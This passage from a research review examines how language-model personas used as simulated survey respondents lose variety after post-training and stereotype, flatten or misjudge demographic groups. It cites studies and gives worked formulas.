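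The personas also differed. Kim and colleagues wrote theirs for the task and specified how each fan should behave, including their use of capitals. A PersonaHub description might identify someone as a PR manager, but the model has to infer how a PR manager would write a poem, and PR managers may write poems much like anyone else. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

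This kind of variety does not show that the simulated people are realistic. Ten fans with ten typing styles make a chat livelier, but Kim and colleagues did not check whether these habits occur in the same proportions among real fans. The *Persona Generators* method goes further by deliberately producing unusual combinations of traits, aiming to cover the range of possible opinions even where few people hold them.

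### How far post-training is to blame

Many researchers suspect that post-training causes persona collapse, because it gives a model one preferred way of answering. Strong evidence shows that post-training reduces variety in general. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions ten times each and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.6. All ten of the post-trained model's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

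Karouzos and colleagues traced where in training the loss occurs, using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from every stage. They measured variety as the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
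|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The two assistants went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but lost variety at different points. Think learned from examples written by only two other models and lost most of its variety immediately. Instruct started from that narrowed version and recovered some variety by learning from a broader set of examples. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters more than the method. The third row partly supports this, since reinforcement learning alone caused little loss of variety.

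On a dataset about contested values, the closest of the 15 tasks to an opinion survey, Think lost 78% of its variety. Losing variety can be an improvement. On one set of programming problems, 62% of the reduction came from eliminating wrong answers, and stories by both assistants beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons judged by another model. But simulated opinion surveys can't improve by eliminating wrong answers, because opinion questions don't have any.

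Neither of these studies used personas. Xiao and colleagues did, but they tested only post-trained models, because base models can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona and a poor result would be ambiguous. In both their study and the Olmo study, switching off a model's written reasoning did not bring the variety back, which suggests that the cause lies in what the model has learned rather than in how it sets out its answers. Karouzos and colleagues go further and claim that no change at the answering stage can solve the problem alone. Their experiment is a narrow basis for ruling out other methods, such as verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several possible answers with a probability for each.

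Survey results for base models are more mixed. *SimBench* (2025) compared simulated and human answers to a large set of questions. Base models tended to be more accurate where people were divided, and post-trained models where people mostly agreed. We would expect this if post-training concentrates probability on the most popular answer. But it also means switching to a base model would make some simulations worse.

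Post-training may also affect variety within and between types of simulated people in opposite directions. It makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, yet Zhou and colleagues found that it often strengthens the effect of a persona. A simulated population would then have too little variety within each type and too much between types, the pattern seen in Xiao and colleagues' high-trait and low-trait personas. Nobody has yet tested this by following the same personas from a base model through each stage of its training. Olmo 3 would make such a test possible, and first-person backstories could replace the instructions that base models fail to follow.

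## Stereotypes and exaggerated group differences

When Xiao and colleagues described personas as highly extraverted, some models gave almost all of them the same extreme level of extraversion. This exaggeration is more harmful when a persona prompt specifies a race, a sex or a political party, because the exaggerated features are then often stereotypes.

### How a label brings out a stereotype

On the inference account, the label "You are a Mexican American" makes the model give more weight to text it associates with Mexican Americans. Most of what Mexican Americans write, whether about their jobs, their children or a film they disliked, doesn't mention their ethnicity, so the model can't easily connect it with the label. Text that does mention it is more often about the group, as in news stories, novels and marketing reports. Writers of such text concentrate on what sets the group apart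 and rarely mention the everyday things its members do like everyone else.

Suppose 15% of Mexican Americans would mention their heritage when describing themselves, but 75% of the Mexican American characters in other people's writing do so. If the label "Mexican American" leads the model to give one third of the weight to self-descriptions and two thirds to other people's writing, it will mention heritage in 0.15 × ⅓ + 0.75 × ⅔ = 55% of its answers.

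Training models to follow instructions may add to the effect. When a prompt gives only one fact about a persona, a model trained this way may emphasize that fact in its answer. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that post-training often strengthens persona effects. It is hard to say how much each process contributes, since researchers seldom have access to a commercial model's training text.

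### False generalisations and exaggerated differences

A false generalisation gives a group a trait that its members are no more likely to have than anyone else. An exaggerated difference starts from a real gap between two groups' averages and makes it too wide. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the shares of two human groups that give some answer, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the simulated shares, we can compare the gaps with a ratio:

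$$R = \frac{s_A - s_B}{h_A - h_B}$$

The simulated gap is the right size if $R$ is 1. A value above 1 means that the simulation exaggerates the gap, a value between 0 and 1 means that it compresses the gap, and a negative value means that it reverses its direction. If the human groups don't differ, $R$ is undefined and any simulated gap is a false generalisation.

Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would pay more for organic food. A simulation that gives 80% and 40% has an $R$ (the simulated gap divided by the real gap) of 4, and one that gives 45% and 55% has an $R$ of −1. Dividing every simulated gap by four would correct the first gap but leave the second reversed. Zhou and colleagues found that reversed gaps are common.

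### Finding the words that mark a group

Early tests for stereotypes relied on sentences that researchers had written or collected in advance, so they could detect only the stereotypes those sentences covered. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) instead had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imagined members of different groups, then identified candidate stereotypes by searching for the words that set one group's descriptions apart.

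The name comes from linguistics, where the ordinary form of a word, such as "lion", is "unmarked" and a form that departs from it, such as "lioness", is "marked". American writers often mention when a character is Black or a woman, but not when he is a White man. The method therefore uses an unmarked group, such as White people, as the reference.

A simple count of words would mostly turn up very common words and flukes. The method instead scores each word by how reliably it separates the two sets of texts. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the number of times the word occurs in the target group's texts and the reference group's texts, and $p$ the number of times it occurs in the whole collection. $N_1$, $N_2$ and $P$ are the corresponding totals for all words. The score is

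$$\delta = \frac{\log\dfrac{c_1+p}{N_1+P-c_1-p} - \log\dfrac{c_2+p}{N_2+P-c_2-p}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_1+p}+\dfrac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the word's log odds in the two sets. Adding $p$ to both counts pulls the odds together, so a rare word needs more evidence to stand out. The denominator estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. A word counts as marked if its score is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

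The table applies this to two invented sets of texts, each 10,000 words long, which together make up the whole collection.

| Word | Target texts | Reference texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| heritage | 40 | 5 | 2.98 |
| lantern | 4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| the | 600 | 560 | 0.72 |

Of the three words, only "heritage" is marked. "Lantern" is four times as common in the target texts but too rare to qualify, and the difference for "the" is tiny relative to how often it appears.

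A marked word is not necessarily a stereotype. The score shows only that a model writes differently about two groups, and real members of those groups might write differently too, so the model's output must be compared with human writing. *Marked Personas* compared the models' descriptions with texts that people had written in response to the same prompts, and found that the models' descriptions contained more stereotypes.

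### What people wrote about themselves

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to later models and compared the results with what people say about themselves. They asked Americans six open questions, such as what an average day was like and which values guided their decisions. After removing replies that seemed AI-written or copied, they had 756 texts from 126 people. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each person, under four prompts that ranged from giving only the person's race to giving their race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 simulated people.

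The table gives some of the words that most distinguished each group.

| Group | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design |

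The models kept using racially coded words even when they had the full profile. A 45-year-old Asian accountant with a husband could presumably talk about work or marriage, but the models kept bringing up race.

Hardly any of these words are insulting. On an automatic rating of emotional tone from −1 to +1, the simulated Hispanic people averaged 0.81 and the real ones 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias". Calling someone resilient is a compliment, but making resilience the typical trait of Black people implies that their lives are mainly about hardship. A safety filter that screens for hostile language would miss this bias.

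The simulated members of minority groups were also unusually alike. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the texts within a group were. These are the results when the prompt specified only race:

| Group | Variety among simulated people | Variety among real people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
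| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

We should expect some loss of variety, because every simulated Asian person had the same one-line description while the real ones had different ages and jobs. But the simulated White people had an equally short description and kept most of their variety. Models seem to write about nearly anything when given the word "White", but tend toward a particular story when given "Asian". Across all groups, variety rose from 1.62 with race alone to 1.71 with the full profile, compared with 1.91 for real people, so the extra facts closed about a third of the gap.

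The paper defines variety as an average distance that can barely exceed 1 for groups of this size, so the published figures are probably doubled. That wouldn't affect the comparisons between groups. The paper also reports high "novelty" for the simulated minorities and interprets this as evidence that the models told very different stories about different races. But the novelty formula compares the variety within a group with the variety of the whole collection, so a group with repetitive texts automatically scores high. The high novelty scores are therefore mostly another measure of the low variety within these groups.

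The comparison between people and models isn't quite fair, either. The models' instructions began with race, while the participants were asked to describe themselves without any mention of it. A person told to write as a Hispanic woman might well mention a grandmother too. *Marked Personas* is stronger on this point because its human writers had the same prompts as the models. The participants' texts may also have been shorter than intended, since the instructions asked for at least 500 words per question in a survey of up to 30 minutes, which would mean writing 100 words a minute without a pause.

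### When the persona crowds out the topic

Researchers want some differences between personas. If a simulated farmer and a simulated banker give identical views on farm subsidies, the simulation has failed. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to separate such differences from caricature. It defines a caricature as a simulation that shows both individuation and exaggeration.

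Individuation means that the persona recognisably changes the model's answers. The researchers generate answers on a topic from the persona and from an unspecified "person", and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing on answers it hasn't seen, the persona has had no detectable effect, so there is no group difference to exaggerate.

Exaggeration means that the answers are more about the persona than about the topic. To measure it, the researchers generate two reference sets. In one, an unspecified person discusses the topic. In the other, the persona talks without being given a topic. They find the words that best distinguish the two sets, using the same kind of score as in *Marked Personas*, and convert sentences containing those words into lists of numbers that represent meaning. If $\bar{e}_p$ is the average for the persona's words and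 $\bar{e}_t$ the average for the topic's words, then

$$V = \bar{e}_p - \bar{e}_t$$

is a direction that runs from the topic to the persona. The position of a simulated answer along it shows which of the two dominates.

A model simulating a Republican might be asked how to store tomatoes. If the answer sounds like anyone else's, it fails the first condition and isn't a caricature. An answer that mentions a vegetable garden in rural Ohio might be individuated but still mostly about tomatoes. One that praises self-reliance and complains about government food standards is much more about the persona.

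GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when simulating political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A specific controversy, such as abortion or gun control, gives the model plenty to write about, but when the topic is bland, the persona is the most distinctive thing in the prompt, so the model draws on it more.

This test needs no human data, so it is easy to run on any model and almost any topic. Without human data, however, it cannot detect all errors. A simulated Republican could pass the test by staying on the subject of taxes while expressing views that few Republicans share. A real person who brings politics into every conversation can also fail it.

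### Writing about other groups in a persona's voice

Stereotypes can also show in the wording of a sentence. People tend to use abstract words for behaviour they expect from a group and concrete words for behaviour that surprises them. Someone who thinks football fans are violent may say that a fan "is aggressive", which describes a lasting trait, but that a librarian "shoved a man at the bus stop", which describes a single event. Negation can have a similar effect, as when somebody describes a fashion model as "not stupid".

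Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for these habits in six open models. The models wrote short texts linking social groups with stereotypical or non-stereotypical attributes, drawn from a new collection of stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about themselves. The team compared texts the models wrote as 11 personas with texts they wrote as a generic AI assistant, measuring how concrete and specific the wording was and how often it contained negation.

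The persona prompts had only a limited effect on any of this. That doesn't make the results on self-descriptions less worrying, because the two studies measured different things. A model could fill a Hispanic persona's life story with salsa and grandmothers and still write about other groups much as the default assistant does. Sommerauer and colleagues take their result as further evidence that personas don't represent the groups they are named after, and warn that the texts may spread stereotypes while seeming to come from a marginalised group. Developers shouldn't assume that a model will write about a group with more insight because its prompt makes it a member.

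### Group gaps in simulated polls

In surveys, researchers can directly compare simulated gaps between groups with the human ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published by Pew Research Center in September 2026, Smith and colleagues created digital twins by giving models profiles of survey-takers, then compared the simulated results with those of high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

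Another part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These two errors often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, if a simulation has 97% of both Democrats and Republicans supporting a policy, it erases the gap between the parties. So a researcher has to check for each error separately.

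A general lean towards Democratic opinions could explain the large errors for Republicans, but it explains the errors for Black adults less well, because most of them vote Democratic. Stereotyping might account for both. Pew's test is not the only one with large errors for groups. Futurism reported that G. Elliott Morris, who had run an earlier test for the survey company Verasight, did not trust simulated samples "at all to represent key groups in the population".

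Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones don't work. Even so, its report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. The model may have learned the results of the familiar polls from news reports, which wouldn't help it with questions that pollsters have seldom asked.

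When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample reduces random variation, but it does not correct the error that arises if a model portrays Republicans inaccurately.

Overall figures can also be accurate when those for subgroups are far off. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the company's first test, simulated answers to common political questions came within four points of the population's, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Sampling error in the human data probably accounts for some of that 30. A poll with only 50 members of a group has a margin of error of about 14 points for that group, so even a perfect simulation could seem inaccurate.

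A single model can exaggerate one group's behaviour and understate another's. When Qwen-2.5-72B had only a list of demographic answers, it exaggerated Democrats' favouritism in the dictator game and understated Republicans' favouritism.

### Real differences, and how large they are

One objection to much of this research is that groups really do differ. Democrats and Republicans disagree about gun control, and older people go to church more often than younger people. A simulation that removed these differences to avoid stereotypes would be wrong, and useless to anyone studying those differences. Even the self-descriptions collected by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues partly support this objection. "Math" and "anime" were among the words that distinguished the real Asian participants, and a critic who found them in a model's output would probably have called them stereotypes.

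That evidence is weak, because the method counts how often a word appears, not how many people use it. With only 26 Asian participants, one person who wrote "anime" a dozen times could have put it on the list. But the general point is right, so we cannot tell whether a simulated difference is a stereotype without comparing its size with the difference among real people.

The comparison can be surprisingly unfavourable to simulations, even when they have the right general idea. Suppose two equally large groups are $d$ points above and below the population's average, and a simulation gets that average right but multiplies the gap by $R$. Its error for each group is

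$$|R - 1| \times d$$

A simulation that gives everyone the population's average has an $R$ of 0, so its error is $d$. A simulation with group differences is therefore more accurate only if its $R$ is between 0 and 2. If it more than doubles the real gap, a user would be better off simulating no group differences.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used persona prompts to have three leading models answer for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. It compared their answers with those from ten high-quality surveys in the US and Canada, on topics that included health, crime and technology. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. Some of this error may come from misjudging the population as a whole rather than the differences between groups.

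But the models also got the gaps between groups wrong, compressing them on some topics and exaggerating them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex or race while erasing differences in people's experience, such as whether they could get services. We would expect roughly this from a model that learns about groups from what others write about them, since people write much more about what men and women supposedly think than about who waits longest for an appointment. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

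To estimate the human gap between two groups to within 5 points on an evenly divided question, a survey needs about 770 respondents in each group. Even then, the comparison with a model is imprecise. If the human gap is 10 points, give or take 5, and the simulated gap is 20, then $R$, the ratio of the simulated gap to the human gap, could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4. Few surveys include 770 members of a small minority, so exaggeration is often hardest to prove for the groups that models are most likely to stereotype.

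## How minority views are distorted or averaged away

Exaggerating how far a minority differs from everyone else is only one way a simulation can misrepresent it. The model may also portray the group as outsiders see it. GPT-4, discussing immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say. The model may also erase disagreement inside the group. Models playing non-binary Americans kept returning to the pain of having their pronouns ignored, as though all non-binary people went by "they", while one real participant used both "he" and "they". Or the model may fail to maintain an unusual combination of traits, so that it argues for military cuts when playing a liberal who favours higher military spending.

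### Insiders, outsiders and models

Researchers need answers from both a group's members and outsiders to find out whose view of the group a model reproduces. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected both from 3,200 people in the United States. Members of a group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers prompted the models with "Speak from the perspective of", followed by one of 16 identities defined by race, gender, generation or disability.

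Some questions were about what life is like for the group in America today. Others were about political issues on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration or gun regulation, and a third set were labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic. The team collected 100 answers per group from each source. They ran the models GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B in the summer of 2023.

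The researchers removed words that named the group, converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, and found the insider's answer and the outsider's answer closest to each model answer. If the outsiders' answers were closer on average, the model was misportraying the group. Because the result might depend on how similarity was measured, they used six measures, including shared words and ratings on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 tests of each persona on the question about daily life and 48 on the two political questions.

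| Persona | Daily life: tests significantly closer to outsiders | Politics: tests significantly closer to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models' answers also resembled those of outsiders in 27 of 48 tests for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. The labelling tasks showed no such effect.

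White people have the highest count, so this isn't only a minority problem. Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom remark on being White, so other people write most of the text that mentions it. They think the same happens to non-binary and visually impaired people because others discuss them so much. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the six measures score the same answers and so aren't independent. For many groups, the human insiders and outsiders also didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model can be "closer to outsiders" while being nearly as close to insiders. Insiders and outsiders differed more clearly for Black people, but the models didn't consistently misportray Black personas.

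The evidence of flattening is more consistent. On nearly every measure, each model gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every group. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale.

### Are minorities flattened more than majorities?

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested for a bias that psychologists had found in people, the tendency to see members of lower-status groups as more alike. In July 2023 they had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each of these eight groups in each of 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, for a total of 52,000. They then measured how similar in meaning each text was to every other text written from the same prompt.

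Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Six other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among White Americans gender made no difference. For example, two nearly identical stories about African American men both open with "In a world divided by prejudice" and have the hero overcome stereotypes and inspire others.

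These gaps are modest. If the similarity scores roughly follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Lee and colleagues also had no human texts for comparison, and in most of their formats the model describes a person from outside instead of answering as one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later addressed both problems using newer models. Their simulated minorities varied less than their simulated White people, while the real groups were about equally varied. Their study isn't an exact replication, but it makes it unlikely that the earlier result was a quirk of one 2023 model.

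### Is the training method to blame?

Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal and flattening result from how developers train models, so newer models trained the same way will have the same faults. In the title of an early version of their paper, they said that models "cannot" portray identity groups. Their first reason is that online text rarely comes with its author's identity attached, so a label such as "a person with impaired vision" mostly leads a model to draw on text about the group, much of it written by outsiders. Their second is that training usually minimises cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for the more likely answer and so discourages a range of answers.

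The claim about cross-entropy is mistaken as it stands. If people give answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the human answers, which the model can't change. The second measures the mismatch between model and people, and it is zero only when the model reproduces the human distribution. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for understating how much a group's members differ, just as it penalised the overconfident models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

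Training can distort the views of small groups because it averages the loss over all text. A group that writes one document in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the total, so learning how its members disagree with one another reduces the average loss very little. A model with limited capacity may instead apply the majority's pattern of disagreement to them. Larger models and more text by the group should reduce this error.

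The experiment can't show whether likelihood training caused the flattening, because all four models had gone through post-training, which itself reduces variety. Even the "uncensored" model had been trained on examples, with the moralising removed. Sampling doesn't explain the flattening, because the main results used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When the team raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its answers turned into gibberish but still varied less than human answers on three of four measures.

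The point about authorship is much stronger. If outsiders wrote most of the text that mentions a group, even a perfectly trained model will reproduce that mixture, and collecting more text in the same proportions won't help. The training data would need to include text that can be linked to the people who wrote it. Angelina Wang and colleagues tried a simple substitute. They replaced "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because names appear next to people's own writing far more often than racial labels do. The answers often moved closer to those of real Black men and women, with a few exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. White names helped less. Each model's weights stayed the same, so some of the error must come from the label.

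*Necessary for What?* (Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) provides a further test, although it wasn't designed as one. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters predicted how real Americans had answered questions about inequality or national identity. For each person, the model saw 15 demographic facts and eight earlier answers. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to other respondents' answers to the same question, then gave it the same information about each person.

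| Survey | Typical size of simulated group differences: language models | Typical size of simulated group differences: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | 21% of the human difference | 74% |
| National identity | 21% | 55% |

Logistic regression also minimises cross-entropy, but it did far better because every answer it learned from was linked to the person who gave it. This result concerns differences between groups, not disagreement within them, but it suggests that better data would remove more of the problem than a new training objective would. The regression can't replace a language model because it works only on questions that people have already answered.

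*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that training language models on survey answers improved some predictions on questions held back from training, though the gains over a method using only people's earlier answers varied. Models may already contain some knowledge of how a group's answers vary. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models are better at describing the distribution of a group's answers than at simulating its members one at a time.

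### Liberals who want a bigger army

Many people disagree with most of their own group. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) calculated that figure in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* and tested whether models can express such people's views. They call a persona incongruous if its opinion is less common inside its group than outside it, even if most of the group holds it.

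Each persona combined one of six labels (liberal, conservative, Black, White, male or female) with one of 60 opinions from Pew surveys. Seven models wrote statements that such a person would agree with, 50 for each persona. GPT-4 then classified each statement as supporting either the intended opinion or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the intended opinion. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4's classifications closely matched those of human judges.

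| Subject of the opinion | No label | Label fits the opinion | Label conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Across the three subjects, scores averaged 9.7 percentage points lower with a conflicting label than with a fitting one. The first column shows that the models could argue for these opinions well enough. A fitting political label raised the score by less than a point, while a conflicting one lowered it by almost 16, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright. On the inference account, the model treats the label as evidence about what the person thinks, and this evidence sometimes outweighs the explicit instruction.

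Liu and colleagues report that training on human feedback made models more steerable, with the largest gains for opinions associated with liberals and women. For models built on Llama 2, the average score was 81.1% after imitation of example answers alone, 87.8% after direct preference optimization, and 90.3% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. Whether it also narrows the gap between ordinary and unusual personas is less clear. These are the political scores, along with the variety in meaning of each model's statements on all subjects:

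| Size | Final training stage | Label fits | Label conflicts | Gap | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Imitating examples | 90.0% | 63.8% | 26.2 | 0.52 |
| 7B | Direct preference optimization | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24.0 | 0.43 |
| 7B | Human feedback | 93.4% | 78.7% | 14.7 | 0.35 |
| 70B | Imitating examples | 86.3% | 75.6% | 10.7 | 0.54 |
| 70B | Direct preference optimization | 90.6% | 81.5% | 9.1 | 0.48 |
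| 70B | Human feedback | 94.1% | 78.5% | 15.6 | 0.42 |

Human feedback was associated with a much smaller gap in the small model and a larger gap in the big model. It may not have caused either result, because the human-feedback models came from another developer and were trained on different data. The loss of variety is more consistent, and is most extreme in GPT-3.5, which was the most steerable model but scored only 0.19 for variety. It nearly always took the assigned side, but made much the same statement each time.

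All these models are now old, and a persona with two traits is about as simple as a mixed one can be. The scoring also rewards one-sidedness, since a real liberal hawk might well sound torn. Newer work approaches the question by measuring how strongly opinions go together across a simulated population. Suppose half of a population is liberal and half wants higher military spending. If the correlation between the two is $\rho$, the share of people who are both is

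$$\frac{1 + \rho}{4}$$

Suppose half of a population is liberal and half is hawkish. If the correlation between the two is −0.2, liberal hawks make up 20% of the population, but at −0.8 they make up only 5%. A simulation that ties opinions together too tightly therefore loses most of the people with unusual combinations of opinions, even if it gets the total for each opinion right. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that opinions in simulated publics are too strongly correlated. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with a 2024 survey on 52 attitudes and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

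Supplying a real person's own answers doesn't fully solve this. Aspen Wang and colleagues gave models one respondent's answers together with another's demographic profile. Real people with household incomes above $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's predictions, the gap between respondents assigned these two incomes was 51 points. When the researchers regrouped the same predictions by respondents' actual incomes, the gap was 2 points. The predictions mostly followed the assigned profile, so this method is likely to misrepresent people who aren't typical of their demographic group.

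### When the average is a better guess

In Ratto's comparison with ten surveys, giving every group the survey average beat three leading models' group-by-group answers. That sounds damning, but the average is a strong competitor. A sample of $n$ group members has a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the group's true share of yes answers. If the group is a distance $d$ from the survey average, using the average is as good as interviewing about

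$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

of its members. On an evenly divided question, a group 15 points from the average gives $n$ = 11, and one about 8 points away gives $n$ = 36. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) estimated these values from real surveys. The overall result was worth 11 respondents for political parties, which are far apart, and 36 for a wider set of 20 demographic and political groups. A simulated group that can't beat it is doing worse than a few dozen interviews.

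Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith found that Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans. Prejudice against these groups in the training text is one possible cause, but a model can produce the same pattern without treating any group differently. If it gives everyone nearly the same answer, its error for each group is roughly that group's distance from that answer, so it is least accurate for the groups furthest from the mainstream. Similarly, da Silva and colleagues found that their models' answers were near the centre of the survey, and that the models almost always scored worst on the pattern of differences between groups. Sampling error in the human data also adds to the measured error for small groups.

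### Why gaps shrink on one topic and grow on another

Other studies disagree about whether models compress the gaps between groups, as Ratto found on some topics, or exaggerate them. In Aspen Wang and colleagues' data, most gaps shrank. Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White ones to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, mostly found the opposite in four models' answers to US and international surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For two groups of equal size and an evenly split yes-or-no question, that would mean the gap grew from 12 points to 82.

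The researchers disagree partly because they counted different gaps. Aspen Wang and colleagues looked only at groups that differed by at least 5 points in reality. A model that put a 10-point gap between two groups on every topic would compress a real gap of 30 points and exaggerate one of 3. Leaving out the small gaps therefore removes the cases where exaggeration is easiest to see. In Chen and colleagues' example about banks, politics makes little difference in reality.

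The topic itself matters too. Suppose a simulated answer mixes the assistant's default, with weight $w$, and whatever the model associates with the group. Both groups share the default, so it drops out of the gap between them:

$$\text{simulated gap} = (1 - w) \times \text{gap in the model's associations}$$

The same model, with the same $w$, can exaggerate one difference between groups and understate another. Suppose $w$ = 0.4. If writers constantly contrast two groups on a subject, the model might associate them with answers 50 points apart. The simulated gap is then 30 points, which triples a real gap of 10. If writers seldom mention a difference, such as how long poor and rich patients wait for an appointment, the model might associate the groups with answers only 10 points apart. The simulated gap is then 6 points, a fifth of a real gap of 30.

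This explanation is my simplification of a messier process in the models, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, gaps should survive best where the label nearly implies the answer, and Aspen Wang and colleagues found this pattern. The typical model reproduced 76% of differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. For religion, the models kept 63% of the typical difference in circumstances and none of the typical difference in attitudes.

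Some of the simulated gaps were also reversed. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' simulations, atheists said it more often. Larger models reproduced more of the real differences, but even the best model in the study, which included commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Terra, reproduced only about 60% of them on the inequality survey, while the regression reproduced 82%.

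### Speaking for other people

Some of the harms are practical. Ratto, whose models erased some real differences in access to services, warns of damage when policy designers or health and employment counsellors rely on simulated groups. If poor residents struggle to see a doctor and the simulation shows everyone coping equally well, a health authority has no reason to put a clinic where they live. Companies that use simulated answers to choose which segment of the public to target can also be misled. When Chen and colleagues did this, they picked the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns of a less obvious danger, that a company might check its product for bias using simulated people and wrongly certify it as fair.

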